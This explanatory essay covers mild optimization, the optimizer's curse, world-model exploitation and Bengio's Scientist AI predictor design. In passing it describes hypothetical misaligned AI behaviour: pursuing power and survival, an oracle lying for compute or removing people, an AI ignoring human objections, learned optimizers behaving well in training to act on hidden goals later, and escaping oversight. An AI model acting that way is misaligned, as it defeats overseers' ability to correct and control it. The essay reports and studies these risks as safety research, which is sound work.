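# Strong belief formation and mild decision-making in AI agents: can the two be separated?

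## What does it mean to optimize beliefs strongly and actions mildly?

An AI agent, such as a chess engine, a warehouse robot or an assistant that books travel, is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on those observations. It predicts what will happen and chooses what to do. Much of the worry about very capable agents concerns how they choose actions, because an agent that searches hard for the highest-scoring action may find one that its designers never thought of and would not have allowed. One proposal for safer AI is to let the agent learn as much about the world as it can, but deliberately limit how hard it optimizes its actions so that it would have only a mild effect on the world.

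The idea presupposes that beliefs and goals are different things in a machine. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) say that a system "has beliefs" about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it, and "has goals" if it is optimizing some objective function, a formula that scores results. By these definitions, a weather model has beliefs about the weather but no goals concerning it.

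### A world model and a decision rule

An agent's world model is the part that predicts what its actions will lead to. For each available action, it gives the probability of each possible outcome, written P(outcome | do(action)). The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to an observation. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. An agent that confused the two would wrongly predict that it could change the weather by moving the needle.

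The part that picks is the decision rule. It takes the world model's probabilities and returns an action. In the textbook version, each outcome has a utility U, a number for how good it is, and the rule computes an expected score for every action:

Expected score(action) = Σ P(outcome | do(action)) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all outcomes. The textbook agent then takes the action with the highest total.

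Engineers can optimize an agent's beliefs or its actions, but "optimize" means something different in each case. Optimizing a world model means adjusting its beliefs to lower its loss on a fixed body of data. The loss measures how far the model's probabilities were from what happened. Optimizing actions means raising a score by changing what happens in the world. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, remarks in *Partial Agency* that optimizing for truth goes "only in one direction", meaning that when beliefs and reality disagree, the beliefs are supposed to change.

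Beliefs and actions also get different feedback. If a forecaster gave rain a probability of 0.3 and it rained, the outcome shows that the probability should have been higher. If an agent tried one route to the station and arrived in twenty minutes, the result doesn't show whether another route would have taken ten. Demski builds on this contrast in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He argues that predictive learning gets its corrections directly from outcomes, while learning to act has to get them from somewhere else, usually from a learned prediction of how much reward will follow. He offers this as conjecture and grants that methods that reinforce whatever actions came before a reward are a partial exception, since they work, though noisily, as long as the same situations keep coming back. If he is broadly right, capable learners tend to need separate parts for predicting and choosing anyway,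 whether or not the separation makes them safer.

### When honesty gets the best score

Lowering a loss improves beliefs only if the loss favours accurate beliefs. A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she holds. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

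Take a forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, and let the penalty be the squared difference between her report r and the outcome, which counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Her expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

An honest report of 0.7 costs her 0.21 on average. Reporting 0.9 costs 0.25, and claiming certainty costs 0.30. She cannot gain by shading her answer in either direction. Now replace the squared difference with the plain distance between report and outcome. Honesty then costs 0.42 and a false claim of certainty only 0.30, so this second rule trains forecasters to exaggerate. (Both calculations assume that the report has no effect on the rain.)

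Machine learning mostly uses another strictly proper rule, the log likelihood, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper that proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", treats a classifier trained this way as having no goal, but holds that a classifier with double weight on one class does have a preference. In the rain example, if errors on rainy days count twice, the best report for a true belief of 0.7 rises to about 0.82. The forecast then also reflects someone's view of which mistakes matter, and a reader can no longer tell how much of it is evidence.

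Strong optimization of beliefs means pushing a proper loss as low as data and computing power allow. The natural end point is the posterior, the one correct set of probabilities under Bayes' rule for a given prior and body of evidence. A predictor at the optimum can report nothing else. Real training only approximates that point, and a low loss on the training data does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere, since a predictor that fits the noise in its training set does worse on new cases. Engineers often stop training early for this reason, and Taylor and colleagues count early stopping as an ad hoc case of the mildness they want in the choice of actions.

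### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, a post from the SatisfIA project on non-maximizing agents, adds that the agent must choose that action by running an optimization algorithm on the score. Without that condition, every agent would be a maximizer, because for any action one can invent a function afterwards that the action maximizes.

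A satisficer accepts any action whose expected result clears a set threshold. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it to describe how people choose.

A quantilizer scores actions drawn from a trusted base distribution and picks one at random from the top fraction q, for example the best 1 percent of the things a human worker might do. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015, and its appeal is that it bounds the expected harm that the score leaves out.

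### Painting one car pink

*Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, introduces mildness with the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. It does not go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars or try to improve "the twentieth decimal place" of its score. Taylor and colleagues describe the same aim as pursuing a goal without trying too hard. By this they mean that the system should reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible.

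Giving the goal a ceiling, an obvious first attempt, does not make a maximizer's actions mild, because the agent is never certain of success. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. One plan might be to paint the car and leave, with a 0.999 probability that the car ends up pink. A more elaborate plan adds spare paint, backup robots and guards around the garage, which raises the probability to 0.9999. Under this utility function, a plan's expected score is its probability of success, so the elaborate plan scores 0.0009 higher. A maximizer chooses the highest-scoring plan however small the margin, so it would choose the elaborate plan over the simple one, and a plan that reached 0.99999 over both.

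The ceiling limits the value of an outcome, but not the effort that goes into making the outcome slightly more likely. According to Yudkowsky, any agent will use up all the energy it can reach if for every plan there is a slightly better one that uses one more erg (a very small amount of energy). Taylor and colleagues give the similar example of an agent told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, which puts its surplus effort into making sure that the count is right and that the sensors had no faults.

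Energy here is an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Other common examples are survival, power and self-improvement. Pursuing such goals can bring an agent into conflict with people even when its assigned task is harmless.

In theory, a satisficer does better. If it accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, painting the car once qualifies, but so does a plan with a 0.99999999 chance that consumes the solar system. The threshold permits mild plans without requiring them, so the agent's behavior depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 percent confidence. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which may well meet the requirement. Yudkowsky sees a deeper flaw in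 that a satisficer may also accept building a maximizer to do the work.

Penalizing side effects does not remove the problem either. An agent that maximizes a score with an impact penalty will push its impact as close to zero as it can, and Yudkowsky expects that effort to cause problems of its own. He thinks a safe agent needs to keep its impact fairly low without trying to minimize it further, because a mild search is less likely to find a flaw in an imperfect penalty.

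Mildness in this sense also differs from weakness. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that many AI systems were mild only because they lacked the resources and ability to optimize harder, and that this would offer less protection as systems improved. They wanted a system that stays mild even when it has both. They called this an open problem, partly because nobody had a clear way to measure how hard a system is optimizing.

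### Three strengths of the proposal

The proposal is to train the world model to the lowest proper loss that data and computing power allow. A decision rule then uses the model's predictions to find a good enough action through a limited search, without maximizing any score.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers making agents optimize less strongly when they act, but judges the method not worth using as a safeguard because it restricts all planning and execution. Advocates of separation can accept much of this and still hope to keep the benefits of knowledge. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which develops the Scientist AI design further, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect an honest predictor without goals to be very useful for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work. How much of that benefit remains depends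 on what "separate" means, and advocates have meant at least three things by it.

The weakest requirement is separate training signals, so that only prediction error adjusts the predictor and any reward for good results adjusts only the decision rule. Ordinary chatbots do not meet this requirement. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a language model trained only to model human text is not goal-directed, but developers typically make it so through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. That later training changes the same network that holds the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues go beyond separating the signals for two parts of one agent. They want training that gives no predictor an advantage from the effects its outputs would have in the world.

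A stronger requirement also puts prediction and choice in separate pieces of software, so that engineers can inspect or limit the chooser without touching the predictor. The SatisfIA project takes this view. Its researchers want a hand-written decision algorithm whose properties they can verify, and they rule out designs in which a single large neural network does everything. They also assume that the agent already has a good, fixed world model, and they postpone the question of how it learns. That makes the decision rule easier to study, but it sets aside the stage at which goals might affect beliefs. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the chooser is a scaffold, an explicit program around the predictor that selects which questions to send it and what to do with the answers. Their safety argument covers the predictor but not agentic scaffolds. The omission matters because a scaffold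 that keeps querying the predictor about what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then does it, turns the predictor into an agent.

The strictest demand is that goals have no influence on inquiry, including what the system tries to predict, how long it thinks about a question and which data it collects. Demski gives a reason for this demand in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. If practical concerns can adjust the part of the system that forms beliefs, they may corrupt it, and with it the feedback that the rest of the system learns from. He cites the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, in which small rules passed credit to one another for useful work. Some rules accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything themselves. Yet Demski finds a fully protected belief system impractical, because a system with limited computing power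 has to concentrate on predicting things that matter, and evidence alone does not determine which things those are.

### Where the separation may leak

Goals may get back in at four points. The first is training, because selecting only for accurate prediction may still produce a model that is itself an optimizer with its own objective, which is the central concern of *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). The second is the search for hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of how to reason without setting up intelligent subsystems, or else how to keep them weak, contained or aligned. The third is the choice of questions, because no finite system can investigate everything, and the usual reason to prefer one question to another is that its answer would help with some goal. The fourth is experiments, because they require the AI to act. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI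 that seeks a cure for Parkinson's disease and plans to multiply robotic laboratories, which would experiment quickly and efficiently but do great damage to the biosphere.

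## Why separate the two instead of making the whole system weaker?

The simplest way to make an AI less dangerous is to make it less capable, with a smaller network, less training data or less computing power. This needs no special architecture, but the system would predict and plan worse. Advocates of separation want to keep the predictions strong because, they argue, an agent needs good knowledge to act mildly, and optimization pressure damages an action score more than it damages a set of beliefs.

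### Mild action needs accurate beliefs

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza delivery drone with a friendly goal. If its map labels a highway as the delivery address, the drone will set the pizza down in traffic. Limiting how hard the drone optimizes would not help, because even a drone that accepts the first good enough route would follow it to the wrong address.

An agent can reject a plan because of its side effects only if it can predict them. A gardening robot told to use the gentlest pesticide that works has to know which pesticides kill bees. Weakening the whole system therefore makes it less able to be careful as well as less able to do damage.

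### Flawed scores

Optimization pressure affects mistakes in beliefs and mistakes in action scores differently. With a proper scoring rule and enough data, comparison with outcomes corrects a predictor's beliefs. An action score can't be corrected this way because it is a stand-in for what people want, written by its designers or trained on examples, and there is no observed correct value to compare it with.

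Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* mentions that IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which gives programmers a reason to write long programs and makes the line count a worse guide to their productivity. An AI that searches widely for high scores causes a similar problem without any intention to cheat, because some of the highest scores are wrong.

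Better knowledge removes only some of these errors. In an example from Arbital, programmers define an AI's target by reference to human brains. The AI at first knows little about brains, so it treats people's objections as evidence about the target and listens to them. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that giving people heroin best meets the target as defined. Its beliefs about the target are now accurate, so it no longer learns anything from people shouting "stop". The definition was wrong from the start, but people were protected from it while the AI was still unsure enough to listen to them.

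This example counts against the idea that more knowledge always makes an agent safer. It is also a good reason to combine strong beliefs with mild decision-making, since a limited search may never reach the flaw.

Optimizing hard for an imperfect measure does not always give bad results, though. If the measure and the real goal are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution, picking the option with the highest measured value is still the best way to get a high real value. Arbital credits this observation to Scott Garrabrant and says that nobody has yet convincingly stated exactly when the curse applies.

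### The optimizer's curse in numbers

Even a score with no systematic bias will mislead an agent that always picks the top-scoring option, because this favours options that were scored too high by chance. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that decision-makers who take their estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect disappointment.

Suppose an agent can take any of 1,000 equally good actions. Its model estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The errors average to zero across the actions, but the top-ranked action is the one with the largest upward error. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the model overestimates the top-ranked action by about 3.24s.

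If the agent picks at random from the top tenth, the average error is the height of the normal curve at the cutoff divided by the fraction above it, or 0.1755 / 0.1, which is about 1.75s. The table compares several ways of choosing, with the last column in units of the original s.

| How the agent picks | Average overestimate | After a better model halves s |
|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked action | 3.24s | 1.62s |
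| At random from the top 1 percent | 2.65s | 1.32s |
| At random from the top 10 percent | 1.75s | 0.88s |
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A better model reduces s, and a milder choice reduces the factor multiplying s, so their effects on the overestimate multiply. Halving s and choosing from the top tenth of actions instead of taking the top one reduces the overestimate to 27 percent of its original size.

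The remedies also behave differently as the search grows. A maximizer that considers a million actions has a multiplier of about 4.9 instead of 3.24. This growth is slow, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives √(2 ln n) as an upper bound for n draws. But the multiplier for a random pick from the top tenth stays at about 1.75 however many actions there are.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment for three equal options at 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the one that really is better. But the overestimate does no harm when the options are equal, because the agent gets the same value whichever it picks.

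The harm comes when the agent's estimates are less accurate for the worse options. In an example from Arbital, an agent chooses among five actions worth $10 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $2, and five that lose $20 each, which it estimates with a standard deviation of $100. A maximizer will choose a bad action about nine times in ten, more often than if it chose at random. Choosing at random from the half with the highest estimates lowers this to about four times in ten. Better knowledge helps much more than mildness in this example, because if a better model cuts the $100 standard deviation to $10, even the maximizer chooses a bad action only about once in 300 tries.

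Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that adjusts the estimates before comparing them. In the simplest version, the agent moves each estimate toward the average, and moves the less reliable ones further. The objection on Arbital is that this assumes the agent's prior and its estimates of its own reliability are correct. A wide enough search will find the actions for which they are wrong.

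### Planners that exploit their models

An agent that plans with a learned world model faces the optimizer's curse at every step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a complete rule for acting) above another when the true order is the reverse. The paper proves that whenever an agent can vary its policy continuously, even within a small range, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or every policy scores the same.

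The theorem guarantees that the agent will rank some plans wrongly, but not that the mistake will lose much reward. The same paper therefore derives a "safe horizon", the number of steps an agent can plan ahead without a ranking mistake that loses more reward than some tolerance. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 1, a model whose probabilities are off by at most 0.01 has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Cutting the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate lets the agent plan about nine times as far. According to *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), planning further ahead hurts because each imagined step is another chance for an error to change the decision, although errors about irrelevant features do no harm.

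Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, tested this in simulated robot tasks. Their planner draws candidate action sequences, uses a model to predict where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to a picture of the goal, and draws new candidates around them. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the planner's top-ranked plan failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68 failures, the real outcome was further from the goal than the model had predicted, typically 2.3 times as far. The same distance measure separated successes from failures well when applied to real outcomes, so the errors were in the predictions.

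The researchers then made the search four times larger. The planner found plans with better predicted outcomes on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, but its successes fell from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. The larger search helped most clearly on PushT, a simpler task where the models' beliefs were already accurate. Successes there rose from 62 to 70 of 96 with one model and from 68 to 70 with the other.

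Jia and colleagues also weakened the world model alone, by storing its numbers at lower precision, and left the search as it was. This comes close to testing what happens when engineers limit an agent's knowledge but not its effort. With the full model, a search that started from human-made demonstrations solved 86 of 96 new PushT tasks. At 6 bits of precision it solved 57, at 4 bits 6, and at 3 bits none. Averaging similar demonstrations and consulting no model at all solved 53 throughout. An agent with poor knowledge would have done better to copy than to optimize. (On Metaworld, too, averaging beat letting the model choose among the same demonstrations, by 127 tasks to at most 87 of 168, though it relied on being told where the robot's hand should end up.)

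These failures come partly from the chooser. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes the error to the planner when a plan looks good only because the model has no experience of the situations involved, since another planner could use the same model and avoid that plan. Improving the model doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), the planner learned through a fixed world model and could exploit its errors. Further fine-tuning reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

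### General competence requires a world model

Engineers can also remove only so much knowledge from an agent if they want it to be useful. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent could become good at many tasks without learning how its environment works.

The setting is an environment with finitely many states, where any state can be reached from any other. The agent sees the current state and picks an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is competent if it achieves each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far it can fall short.

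Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem establishes that anyone who can observe the agent's choices can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent achieves goals half as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5), and a transition has probability P = 0.5. The error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle sequences of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of subgoals.

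The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot knows how often a sticky door opens when pushed, and an experimenter wants to find out. She gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways: over 100 pushes, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit to one with its first move. If the door opens 70 percent of the time and r is 20, a competent robot bets on "more than 20". As the experimenter raises r, the robot changes its bet at around 70, and she can conclude that the probability is about 0.7. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model without looking inside the robot. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so the error depends on δ.

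Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. The researchers prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from the behavior of such an agent, even an optimal one. Imperfect agents can also remain ignorant of rare events, which matters for safety because some disasters are rare. Finally, the theorem does not show that an agent uses the information in its policy to plan.

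The original proof also requires a deterministic agent that can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions for agents with δ below 0.5. Cifuentes notes that the extension may fail if the agent is under time pressure, because his proof lets it wander at random for an unlimited time. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent can observe.

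The theorem means that weakening an agent by cutting its knowledge eventually reduces the range and length of the tasks it can do. Although competence across many goals requires a world model, the theorem doesn't imply that a world model brings goals with it. For example, a complete table of what each action would do in a warehouse is a world model, but it contains no preference about where the boxes go. Whether training a large predictor tends to produce goals as a by-product is a separate question.

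### Is the world model itself dangerous?

Critics can reply that a strong world model is most of what a dangerous agent needs. Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate world model can be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective, with no further experience of the environment. Anyone who has the model can supply the objective and a standard search algorithm. Even the search may be unnecessary in some cases. Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a system trained to predict both observations and actions can act as a world model or as a policy, depending on which it is used to predict. The knowledge may also be harmful without an AI agent, since a model that predicts how viruses behave could help someone design a more dangerous one.

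*IMWM* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a planner the true dynamics of its environment, in effect a perfect world model, but kept its search as limited as before. The planner barely improved, and did worse on one task, because it still did not find the right actions. This is slightly reassuring, since it shows that a system can predict perfectly and still plan badly. But someone with enough computing power can often run more search, so this gap is not much of a safeguard.

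The main reply is that these dangers depend on who uses the model. As Levine remarks, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. A predictor without goals does nothing with its knowledge until a person or program queries it, so its owners can restrict who may query it and about what. The owners of a strongly goal-directed agent would also have to worry about what the agent itself does with its knowledge.

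This reply depends on the restrictions holding, and they fail if someone steals the model or if its owners connect it to a scaffold that pursues a goal. A weaker system is therefore safer against misuse than a separated one. This is a reason to limit the knowledge or access to it, not to join the knowledge to a strong optimizer, because an agent with the same world model could be misused in the same ways and could also cause harm that no user intended.

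## Can a predictor be trained at full strength without acquiring goals?

The proposal to give an AI strong beliefs assumes that engineers can make a predictor very accurate without giving it goals. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, has made the most detailed argument that they can. Bengio's team proposed its design, Scientist AI, earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits affordances and goal-directedness but aims for as much intelligence as possible.

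The 2025 paper described a system with no situational awareness, meaning no understanding of its own place in the world. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that a powerful enough system would probably form hypotheses about itself anyway. The formal argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 no longer depends on this condition. Their predictor is allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects must not influence its training.

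Language models can pick up goals from their training text as well as from reinforcement learning. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio points out that people with goals wrote the text these models learn to imitate. Scientist AI changes both the data and the training signal.

### Probabilities of statements

A language model gives probabilities for the next piece of text, while the Scientist AI predictor gives the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

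Formally, the predictor Q takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number Q(y | x). The number should match the posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that specify how each fact about the world depends on others, and it gives shorter programs more weight. Training lowers a loss J, which is zero only if the predictor agrees with the posterior on every query.

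Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data determine its answers, regardless of what effects those answers would have. An answer that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if the data are poor.

### "A wrote X" and "X is true"

Most available training text consists of claims people made, many of them false. In a step called contextualization, a program would therefore label every record before training. It would mark measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements as facts, and everything else as a "communication act" with its source, venue and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would become a true record that the society made this claim in 2025.

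The predictor then has to explain why people wrote what they did. For each record that A wrote X, the training procedure includes "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the predictor must give it a probability.

Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.5 to a drug working, and the manufacturer claims on its website that the drug works. If manufacturers make this claim for 95 percent of drugs that work and 90 percent of those that don't, the claim raises the probability to only 0.51. If an independent laboratory reports success for 80 percent of drugs that work and 10 percent of those that don't, its report of success alone would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.89. A system that imitated both texts would learn to say that the drug works, but not how strongly each text supports that conclusion.

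Contextualization does not remove knowledge of how people pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues note that an accurate Scientist AI predictor could in principle be used to recover a language model's predictions, by asking it which word a writer would use next. The labels are meant to let users ask about the world rather than about what someone would write.

This depends on "X is true" keeping its intended meaning. In politics or psychology, nearly all the records are things people said or wrote, so the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as "well-informed people would write X". Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many records, including translations, measurements and contradictory claims. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "an expert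 wrote X" when everything else is the same.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some support, using artificial training texts. Each text contains two claims, and if the first is true, the second usually is too. A model can therefore predict the second claim better if it infers from the first whether the text is truthful. This shows that text prediction alone can lead a model to represent truth. But the false claims in these texts are random, so the truth is the only pattern to learn. Real misconceptions are often widely shared, so a model trained on real text might predict well by tracking popular opinion instead.

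### Training that ignores consequences

Researchers have long worried about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a system rewarded for making good predictions forever might lie now to get more computing power later, or might get rid of people to make the world easier to predict.

Scientist AI avoids this reward by training the predictor on a fixed set of past observations. The loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. This means developers can't select the version that made the best predictions after release, since it might have done so by changing the world. They can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, where they are treated like any other records.

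Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, in terms of futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Consider a fair coin toss next year. Swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" leaves the past alone and does not alter any prior probability. A symmetry σ is any reversible relabeling of possible worlds with these two properties. If σy is the statement y after the relabeling, a predictor is consequence-invariant when

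Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every symmetry and every query. For the coin, it must give heads and tails the same probability.

The posterior always passes this test because it depends only on the prior and past data, and σ changes neither. A loss that rewards outcomes fails the test. For example, if it gave better scores to predictors whose answers led to heads, swapping heads and tails would change the scores.

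A half-trained predictor would also fail a test of invariance, because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore require invariance only of the training process, which must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike. They acknowledge that this requirement is hard to check from the predictor's behavior. They also have not worked out exactly how the formal definition relates to the practical rule against using consequences in training.

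### Steering a random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a point that moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right is whatever the predictor announces, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so the predictor can steer the point by choosing among them without losing accuracy.

The prior in the example treats left and right alike, so a mirror reflection around 0 is a symmetry. A consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

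Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

where z is the point's position. If it announces 0.7 at position 3, it must announce 0.3 at position −3, and at 0 it must announce 0.5. It therefore can't steer the point to 5 from every side, because it would have to favour steps to the right at both 3 and −3.

Bengio and colleagues concede that the equation does not rule out steering toward a target that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Position 0 is such a target because it is its own mirror image. A predictor that outputs 1/4 at every positive position and 3/4 at every negative one satisfies the equation and drives the point toward 0. In the long run, the point would spend 78 percent of its time within one step of 0. Without steering, it would be about 80 steps away on average after 10,000 steps. The equation does rule out favoring 5 over −5, but a predictor can still satisfy it while pulling the point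 toward 5 on the right and toward −5 on the left, which favors both targets over all other positions.

In a second version, the point moves around a circle and starts from a random position. Every rotation of the circle is now a symmetry, so the predictor can't favour any position. The strength of the protection thus depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, and on whether the predictor's language can describe them. Bengio and colleagues do not analyze realistic cases, and it is not obvious what the counterparts would be for an outcome such as an AI escaping human oversight.

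### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training ignores consequences, the predictor will make errors, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a predictor with a dangerous pattern of errors.

The designers specify a harmful event H, for example that the AI escapes human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, is too likely to cause H. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, its answers raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. A threshold of 0.69, for instance, corresponds to roughly doubling the odds. The theorem makes this comparison with the posterior's probabilities because nobody knows the true ones.

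At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Predictors in one band are about equally far from the posterior overall but make different mistakes. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialized networks before training. C_bad is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training never multiplies the share by more than a thousand, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

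The proof is that the overall probability is an average of the shares in the bands, and no share can exceed C_bad × R_shell. The argument for safety therefore depends on whether the two factors are small.

For R_shell to be small, dangerous predictors must be rare even among the random networks that happen to predict as well as the trained one. This is a stronger requirement than Bengio suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. Random networks are mostly harmless because they are incompetent, so dangerous ones could be rare overall but still common among those that predict well. Networks that predict this well are so scarce that researchers could not expect to find any by drawing networks at random.

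The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In an example from the paper, the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. The predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 replies. If it had a 1 percent chance of making each error independently, the chance of making them all would be 10^−20,000.

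Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. Independence matters because a predictor with one mistaken belief, such as that constant agreement is good for lonely people, might approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If 1 percent of equally accurate predictors had that belief, at least 1 percent of them would be dangerous.

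The argument for a small C_bad is that no training signal points toward dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they share some feature that it does respond to. Researchers could test for this by comparing predictors with the same loss and checking whether the dangerous ones can be identified by, for example, their gradients.

| Premise or result | Status |
|---|---|
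| The posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved, relative to the chosen prior |
| The probability is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| R_shell is small | Argued, but not established for any specific harm |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the lack of a training signal for consequences |
| The posterior's own guarded answers are safe | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its intended meaning | Assumed, but open to testing |
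| The prior and the choice of data are neutral | Assumed |

In practice, researchers cannot calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. They could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

### Goals that training does not reward

A training process that does not reward goals may still produce them. For example, a predictor trained on the games of chess grandmasters gets no reward for winning, but it will predict better if it can work out which moves win. Training may therefore teach it to search for winning moves. This search does not yet give the predictor a goal of its own, because the predictor uses it only to estimate what a player will do. The worry is that a similar process could start choosing the predictor's answers for their effects on the world.

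Hubinger and colleagues raised this concern in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. They noted that a network with its own objective might even perform well in training because doing so helps it achieve that objective later.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses by results. The reason is that such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. One commenter objected that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations, which involves no captive agent. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be an agent.

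Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor at zero loss matches the posterior exactly, so it cannot pursue anything else. Above zero loss, their bound does not depend on why a predictor gives dangerous answers, so a hidden optimizer and an ordinary error both count toward R_shell if they have the same effect. The predictor also keeps no memory between queries, which makes a long-term plan harder to carry out.

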